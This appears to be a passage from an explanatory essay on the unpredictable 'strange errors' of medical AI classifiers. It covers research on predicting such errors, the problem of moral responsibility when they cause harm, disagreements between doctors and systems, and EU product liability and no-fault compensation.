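Rathkopf and Heinrichs hold that it is "practically (if not logically) impossible" to anticipate the nature and magnitude of strange errors. Radicality makes it hard to guess what the wrong answer will be, and subtlety makes it hard to tell which inputs will produce it. Psychologists have tested people's ability to do each, though with everyday images rather than scans.

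Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to "think like a machine". In one experiment, 200 participants looked at 48 meaningless patterns that the classifier AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, they chose between AlexNet's label and one drawn at random from the other 47 patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Most participants also beat chance in harder versions, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify.

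Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to the way Zhou and Firestone had reported most of these results. The percentage of participants who do better than chance can be high even if each of them does only slightly better. When there were 48 labels to choose from, a participant who matched the classifier on 2 patterns out of 48 counted as agreeing with it, and by this measure 45 per cent of blindfolded people would have agreed too. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead:

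| Task in Zhou and Firestone's experiments | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Classifier's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Classifier's label among all 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Matching a label to one of 8 images resembling television static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| What an altered handwritten digit was mistaken for | 89% | 16% | 11% |

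In new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues replaced the random alternatives to each label with ones that also fit the pattern. For a fluorescent orange curve labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Over ten patterns, people agreed with the label 28.5 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent when the alternatives were random and 25 per cent for guessing. People had apparently been ruling out labels that didn't fit the colour or shape, which is a real but modest ability.

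Unaltered photographs are closer to what Rathkopf and Heinrichs have in mind. *When will AI misclassify?* (Nartker, Zhou and Firestone, 2023) reports five experiments with natural adversarial examples like those in ImageNet-A. In the first, participants accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. In the next three, participants also predicted how, for instance that a machine might label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella as a broom. Participants in these four experiments chose between two options at a time. In the fifth, participants saw photographs one at a time in a continuous stream and could still anticipate the errors.

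The results count against the claim that predicting strange errors is practically impossible, at least for photographs whose oddities people can see. But it is easier to recognise "sundial" as the likely mistake when it is one of two options than to think of it unprompted, and Dujmović and colleagues' results show how much the choice of options can matter. People may also need help to use this ability. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites the team's earlier finding that people tend to assume an AI system reaches decisions as they do, which is the anthropocentrism that Rathkopf and Heinrichs warn about. In the 2021 study, participants caught more errors when they saw a map of the parts of a picture that had influenced the classifier, or were given examples.

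Software can predict errors too. In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (2025), Han and Zhang trained "mentor" models to predict when another image classifier would be wrong. Mentors trained on the classifier's mistakes on slightly perturbed images could also predict its errors on other kinds of images, both familiar and unfamiliar. Some could also predict the errors of classifiers with different designs. This is evidence that even errors with imperceptible causes have patterns, although someone who knows that a classifier will probably fail on an image may still not know what it will answer.

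### Why a doctor has a harder task

Herrmann and colleagues doubt that the experiments with human participants carry over to medicine, for four reasons:

- The photographs varied widely. Some were close-ups, some had no colour, and some showed an object in an unusual setting, such as a bus in a snowstorm. Radiological images differ from one another in ways that are much harder to see.
- Medical systems often give only a yes-or-no answer, while an everyday object leaves far more room for error.
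- Participants knew what the photographs showed. A physician consults a system precisely because the diagnosis is uncertain.
- Some causes of error are imperceptible. Even where they are visible, a physician who has never seen the training data can't tell that a scan departs from it.

The lack of a known right answer is the most important of these, as Herrmann and colleagues say. Someone who can see that a picture shows a bus only has to judge whether a machine would identify it correctly, while a physician has to diagnose the patient and judge whether the machine is wrong at the same time. The point about yes-or-no answers is less convincing, because anyone who predicts that such a system will err also knows which answer it will give.

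All four reasons concern a physician at work. Before a hospital adopts a system, its developers can study old scans whose diagnoses later tests have confirmed, so they are in much the same position as the participants. They can have specialists or a mentor model predict which scans are likely to cause errors, then check the predictions. Specialists would still be unable to predict errors with imperceptible causes, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs's claim is about what anybody could anticipate before deployment, so the developers' position matters more than the physician's.

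### Buckner's theory of artefacts

Rathkopf and Heinrichs think the way to anticipate strange errors would be a theory of the kind the philosopher Cameron Buckner called for in 2020. Buckner uses the term "artefacts" for patterns that deep networks pick up and people do not. Some artefacts help a network make correct predictions, so they are not necessarily mistakes. If we knew which artefacts tend to produce strange errors, we could look out for them. Rathkopf and Heinrichs see no general solution so far, despite a surge of research on defences against adversarial attack.

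The HLRS blog post argues that a theory of a model's artefacts is impossible. To be useful, such a theory would have to predict the artefacts without anyone running the model. But only the trained model picks up exactly those patterns, and there is no reason to expect another method to find the same ones. The post concludes that such a theory would amount to a justified general principle of induction, a rule for telling which past regularities will continue.

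A puzzle from Nelson Goodman underlies this. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so we can't determine from the evidence alone which pattern to project into the future. According to the post, Buckner himself finds only pragmatic reasons for preferring "green", and if there is no deeper reason, there can't be a theory of which patterns a network will project.

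This standard is too high. Rathkopf and Heinrichs ask for knowledge of patterns that *tend* to cause strange errors, and people routinely acquire such knowledge without solving the problem of induction. Pharmacologists predict side effects, though not every one in every patient. Han and Zhang's mentors also predict some of a classifier's errors on new images without running the classifier on them. A partial theory could still prevent harm, though the post is right about a complete theory that lists every artefact in advance.

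A more practical difficulty is telling bad artefacts from good ones. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a system that marks tissue far from a suspected tumour as evidence of the tumour. That could be a bizarre error, but it could also be a real correlation that no doctor has noticed, since severe chronic diseases affect the whole body. A hospital that rejected every pattern its doctors found irrelevant would sometimes reject a real correlation.

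### Humphreys's limit on strangeness

Humphreys, who devised the example of Roger and the hippopotamus, suggested limiting the size of errors without predicting them. Scientists would first turn their judgements of similarity into a measure of distance between answers. They would then agree on a threshold, δ. If *g(X)* is the model's answer to input *X* and *t(X)* is the true answer, the condition is:

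distance between *g(X)* and *t(X)* ≤ δ, for every possible input *X*

Humphreys proposed this as a condition for counting a model as reliable. Rathkopf and Heinrichs turn it into an ethical rule that hospitals should use only models that meet the condition, and then raise two difficulties.

One difficulty with requiring every answer to be within δ of the truth is that nobody can know whether a model meets the requirement, since tests cover a limited sample and the requirement covers every possible input. Testing can show only that no answer so far has been farther than δ from the truth, and developers who test their models thoroughly can already say something like that. The other difficulty is that a strict limit would probably exclude some accurate models that are occasionally strange in favour of models that are never strange but are wrong more often. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think this is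 hard to justify where accuracy matters more to patients than the absence of strangeness. It may be justified where a single wild error could do great harm.

Despite the first difficulty, testing can still be useful if hospitals accept a limit on the rate of strange errors instead of a guarantee that there are none. The rule of thumb for severe errors also works for strange ones: if *n* tests show none, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. If a model makes a strange error with probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 representative cases with confirmed diagnoses and no strange errors. Specialists would have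 to judge the strangeness of only the wrong answers, about 300 for a model with 99 per cent accuracy.

Much here depends on the word "representative". Hendrycks and colleagues measured the statistical difference between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation pictures and got a score of about 50, compared with about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets. A classifier could pass any number of tests on ordinary ImageNet pictures and still fail on ImageNet-A.

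### Unhuman errors in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent evidence concerns general-purpose models that take both text and images, rather than classifiers with a fixed list of labels. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of these models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The original questions had to have "shock value", meaning that a leading model's failure would look absurd. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8 per cent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

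Shock value resembles radicality, but it depends on how easy the question is, while radicality depends on how wrong the answer is. Counting three mugs instead of four is an error on an easy question, but the answer is not far off. Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the scores overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

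Other tests show larger gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 per cent. These results came out in July, and stronger models have appeared since. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), before the testers added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models failed 16 per cent of 2,876 visual questions in each of three attempts. The figure for counting questions was 61.8 per cent. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by cause and found that when five or more models failed a task, typically 80 per cent of them failed for the same reason.

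Failures this regular are unlike human ones, but anyone who has seen these results can expect a model to have trouble with counting, even if they can't predict what number it will give. People also share some of the models' odd failures. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and language models made similar errors on everyday problems about cause and effect after a single-word change that altered the right answer.

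There is less evidence of radical errors in medicine. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a review of how pathologists and AI systems detect cancer growing along nerves, says that AI errors can differ in kind from human ones and may recur across similar cases. Its examples include mistaking smooth muscle for nerve, which is a much less radical error than mistaking a cube for a hippopotamus. *Robust slice-level stroke classification in non-contrast head CT via structural consistency regularization* found that most of a stroke classifier's high-confidence errors involved faint or ambiguous signs. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, every model tested misclassified the same 823 images of skin lesions, whereas chance would produce about 3 at most. The paper attributes such errors to ambiguity in the images that also misleads experts.

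A trivial change also misled a system that classified skin lesions. Herrmann and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that the classifier diagnosed melanoma because of marks a physician had drawn on the patient's skin. The marks were plainly visible, and any dermatologist would have ignored them. The system had a yes-or-no task, and its error was subtle in Rathkopf and Heinrichs's sense. A doctor who knows about the error can prevent it by photographing the skin before marking it.

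## Who is responsible when a medical system makes a strange error

Before anyone had noticed this error, it would have been unfair to blame a dermatologist whose pen marks led to a false diagnosis of melanoma. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think that strange errors put the engineers who build medical systems in a similar position. Their argument concerns culpability, which is being open to moral blame for an outcome:

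1. On most philosophical accounts, people are culpable only if they are aware of the probable consequences of their actions and of the moral significance of those consequences.
2. Nobody can foresee the nature or magnitude of strange errors, so the engineers lack this awareness.
3. Ignorance is still no excuse for people who neglected to do something that would have cured it. The philosopher Holly Smith's term for such neglect is a "benighting omission". A doctor commits one by prescribing penicillin without checking the patient's record for allergies.
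4. Without a theory of artefacts, no inquiry would have told the engineers what their system's strange errors would be like, so they have committed no benighting omission.
5. So they are not culpable for the harm that strange errors do.

Step 4 is too strong, because people and software can predict some strange errors. A developer who never looks for them has failed to make an inquiry that might have helped. After researchers published the finding about skin markings in 2019, anyone who built a similar system without testing for them was ignorant through neglect. So the argument excuses, at best, errors of a kind that nobody has yet reported.

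Step 2 also assumes that blame requires detailed foresight. A driver who runs a red light doesn't know whom the car will hit or how badly, but we still blame the driver for the injury. Developers likewise know that a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment. If a brain tumour goes untreated, it makes little difference to the patient whether the system called it meningitis or something more plausible. The developers have a better excuse than the driver, since their system may help far more patients than it harms, but only if they had good enough reason to release it despite what they didn't know.

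### Harm without blame

Rathkopf and Heinrichs say that developers remain culpable for ordinary errors if they test carelessly or ignore the results when deciding how to deploy a system. Even with strange errors, developers can measure how often the system fails. Anyone who knows that strange errors occur also has a second-order duty to allow for their own uncertainty about what those errors will be like. Rathkopf and Heinrichs add that having read their paper is enough to know that strange errors occur.

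The paper's introduction says that there can be harm for which no one can be blamed, but near the end Rathkopf and Heinrichs say that gaps in which nobody is at all culpable are unlikely. These statements are compatible, since unlikely things can happen, but the second-order duty doesn't explain why blameless harm should be unlikely. Suppose a developer tests a system thoroughly and warns hospitals about strange errors. A hospital uses it cautiously and tells its patients about the risk, but a strange error still injures one of them. Everyone has done their duty, and by Rathkopf and Heinrichs's own argument nobody could have foreseen the error. The duty makes people culpable only when they neglect it, so as people become more careful, a larger share of the remaining harm should be blameless.

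Even neglect may not make anyone culpable for the injury. If a hospital fails to mention strange errors to a patient who would have accepted the risk, it has wronged her, but telling her would not have prevented the injury.

Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for cases in which a machine does harm and nobody is a fitting target of blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, arguing that people can be responsible for what a learning system does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023), Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby discuss a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. A system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He defers to the system and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of the cancer.

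Lang and colleagues also use Smith's work on ignorance, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Rathkopf and Heinrichs. They argue that choosing an opaque system is itself a benighting *act*, because clinicians and hospitals knowingly give up insight into how it reaches a diagnosis and what errors it might make. They hold clinicians responsible for that choice, though not for the system's answer.

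Both claims could be true, since someone may have chosen to use a system about which there is nothing more to find out. How much blame the choice deserves depends on the alternatives. Lang and colleagues concede that a hospital without the system also lacks knowledge, though in a different way, because it must rely on biased and fallible people. Choosing the more accurate option then hardly seems blameworthy. It would be worse to choose an opaque system over an equally accurate one that doctors could understand.

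Lang and colleagues propose that the people involved voluntarily accept responsibility, even though they are not strictly to blame. The companies that build a system would take responsibility for anticipating errors and preventing them from recurring. Clinicians and hospitals would take responsibility for explaining recommendations to patients and answering for past harm, which can include compensation. Lang and colleagues hold that refusing this responsibility would be wrong but not blameworthy, which leaves a patient with little recourse if the companies and hospitals refuse.

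### Many hands and the wish for punishment

It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for an error. Rathkopf and Heinrichs note that a company or research group usually develops a neural network for general classification, and an independent group then adapts it for medicine. This creates the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them liable. The problem would exist even if every error were foreseeable, but strange errors make it worse because the original developers may know little about the medical use, and the second group little about the original training.

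A victim may still want retribution but be unable to identify anyone who deserves it, which John Danaher calls a *retribution gap*. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think that such gaps may well occur and that we may have to give up some of our retributive habits. The idea could also reconcile their two statements about blame. Several people may each be slightly culpable, one for a hasty test and another for a missing warning, without any of them deserving punishment for a death.

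Rathkopf and Heinrichs suggest that informed consent may require doctors to tell patients about strange errors, so that patients can decide whether they want AI involved in their care. Developers, operators and users who conceal the problem are culpable if unforeseeable harm follows. Rathkopf and Heinrichs admit that strange error will be hard to explain to lay people. A doctor could say that the system is right more often than she is but may occasionally make a mistake that no doctor would make. This would be honest, but it would not tell the patient how bad the mistake might be.

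Rathkopf and Heinrichs also propose restitution that does not depend on fault. They intend it to supplement attempts to assess culpability and hold bad actors liable.

### When a doctor and a system disagree

Official guidelines often make the doctor responsible for catching a system's mistakes. Herrmann and colleagues, who have given the fullest account of strange errors since the paper appeared, question whether this is fair. They use the term "ultimate human responsibility" for the idea that the person using a system, in medicine the doctor, must counter its errors. They mean moral responsibility, not legal liability.

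Rathkopf and Heinrichs give the example of a doctor who is right in 85 per cent of cases and disagrees with a system that is right in 95 per cent. She has her own evidence, including the scans, the test results, the patient's history and what she noticed when examining him. An opaque system gives her only its answer, like a colleague who announces a diagnosis and refuses to give reasons, so she can assess the system only by its record.

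If the success rates were all she knew, she should defer to the system, for the same reason as in the oncologist's case. But Herrmann and colleagues point out that she knows more about her own success rate than about the system's. She knows whether she is tired, whether the images look like those she is used to, and whether this is a textbook case. On an easy case, her chance of being right may be far above 85 per cent. She can't adjust the system's figure in the same way, because she has never seen its training data, and a case that is easy for her may be extremely hard for the system. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that there is no rational way to resolve the disagreement.

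Lang and colleagues mention a real system with these strengths and weaknesses. Google's software for reading mammograms made fewer errors on average than American radiologists, but it missed a cancer that all six radiologists in a test had found.

There are exceptions. The doctor can reasonably overrule the system if her diagnosis depends on something it had no access to, such as the feel of a lump. She may also be able to order another test.

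Even without such evidence, a hospital could give her a more useful figure than the two success rates. It could ask doctors to record how confident they are before they see the system's answer, wait for confirmed diagnoses, and then count how often the doctor or the system was right when the two disagreed. If confident doctors had been right in 70 of 100 disagreements, she would have good reason to keep to her diagnosis, even if nobody could explain the system's errors. Collecting enough cases would take time, and an update to the system could make the figures obsolete. Herrmann and colleagues are therefore right that a doctor who has only the two success rates can't resolve the disagreement, but a hospital that keeps good records might be able to.

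Explanations of the system's answers, such as a heat map of the parts of a scan that most influenced them, don't give doctors a simple way to identify strange errors. A heat map shows which data mattered but not why, so it can't settle whether highlighted tissue far from a tumour is a bizarre error or a real correlation. It also provides nothing like a differential diagnosis, in which a doctor rules out rival explanations of the symptoms one by one. Similar cases from the training data might show that the pattern is common, but researchers, not the attending physician, would have to work out whether it is a coincidence. And if the cause of an error is imperceptible, the map will highlight a place where the physician can see nothing unusual. The maps that helped Folke and colleagues' participants were of everyday pictures, not of scans with an uncertain diagnosis.

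Herrmann and colleagues therefore think the doctor's ultimate responsibility is worth reconsidering, though they do not want to abolish it everywhere. A radiologist usually has time to ask for a second opinion, whereas a surgeon repairing a heart valve has only minutes to consider a system's advice on where to stitch. Another system under development shows whether blood is reaching a newly stitched join, which surgeons can otherwise check only by inspecting their stitches. It would be implausible to demand as much explanation, or as much responsibility for errors, in these cases as in radiology. Herrmann and colleagues want researchers to develop standards for each kind of use, including how to respond to disagreements and when a doctor has done enough.

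Relieving the doctor of responsibility would shift more of it to manufacturers and health-care institutions. But if Rathkopf and Heinrichs are right, the manufacturers and institutions may also be blameless, and the patient will still need compensation.

### Compensation without a culprit

A no-fault scheme pays injured people without requiring them to prove that anyone behaved badly. Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett have argued that the introduction of AI is a new reason to adopt such a scheme in health care. European Union law already makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products that first go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under a directive from 1985.

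The new directive covers software, and its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024, final text before publication). An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, which largely removes the problem of many hands for compensation. A doctor's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

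A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. One wrong diagnosis would not normally prove a defect, since nobody can expect a classifier to be perfect. But the strangeness of an error may help the patient's case. Courts must presume a defect if the patient shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage, and the recitals to the European Union's law give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. A classifier that gives an absurd answer to a clear scan is more like that bottle than one that confuses two similar tumours.

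If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, courts must also presume it once the patient shows that it is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a possible source of such complexity. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. A warning alone does not make a defective product safe, so telling patients about strange errors would not by itself protect the manufacturer.

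The manufacturer's best hope is the *development risk defence*, which removes liability if the manufacturer proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the company itself knew. The defence is close to Rathkopf and Heinrichs's claim that no inquiry would have revealed the errors, and a manufacturer's lawyer could well cite their paper.

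Whether the defence succeeds may depend on how broadly a court defines the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered the particular pattern that led a system to mistake a tumour for meningitis, but researchers have known for years that classifiers tend to make errors of this sort. In *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, Izquierdo Grau argues that unpredictability is a risk implicit in any product that incorporates AI, so manufacturers cannot treat it as unknown, though other scholars he quotes expect the defence to play a key role for automated vehicles. He was writing about the 2022 draft, but the defence survived in much the same form. He also argues that a self-driving car's decisions are fairly predictable because they draw on data from a whole fleet. That is less convincing for strange errors, which occur even in classifiers trained on very large collections of images.

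The European Union's recitals support his view. They state that a manufacturer who designs a product to be able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. But this passage is about products that can learn or acquire new features after release, so it may not apply to a classifier that does not change after sale.

The defence also seems to fail if the defect becomes discoverable while the manufacturer still controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates. A manufacturer might therefore escape liability for the first false melanoma diagnosis caused by pen marks, but not for one that occurred after the finding was published. Individual countries can also restrict the defence by keeping existing exceptions or, if the public interest justifies it, adding new ones for particular categories of product. Spain, for example, has excluded the defence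 for medicines and food, and a country could try to do the same for medical AI.

National law still governs negligence claims against doctors and hospitals. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier. It would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers and presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reported. The notice of withdrawal came out on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The withdrawal matters more to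 victims of carelessness than to victims of unforeseeable errors, who would have had no fault to prove even under the directive.

The product liability directive doesn't help every victim of a strange error either. A system that errs very rarely may be as safe as people are entitled to expect, and then it is not defective, however bizarre the error. But the European Union allows its member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of defective products when nobody is liable, and also to run schemes outside liability law. Some already compensate people for harm from medicines that were not defective. A similar scheme for medical AI would come closest to what Rathkopf and Heinrichs recommend, though patients would probably still have to show that the system's error, rather than their illness, had caused the harm.
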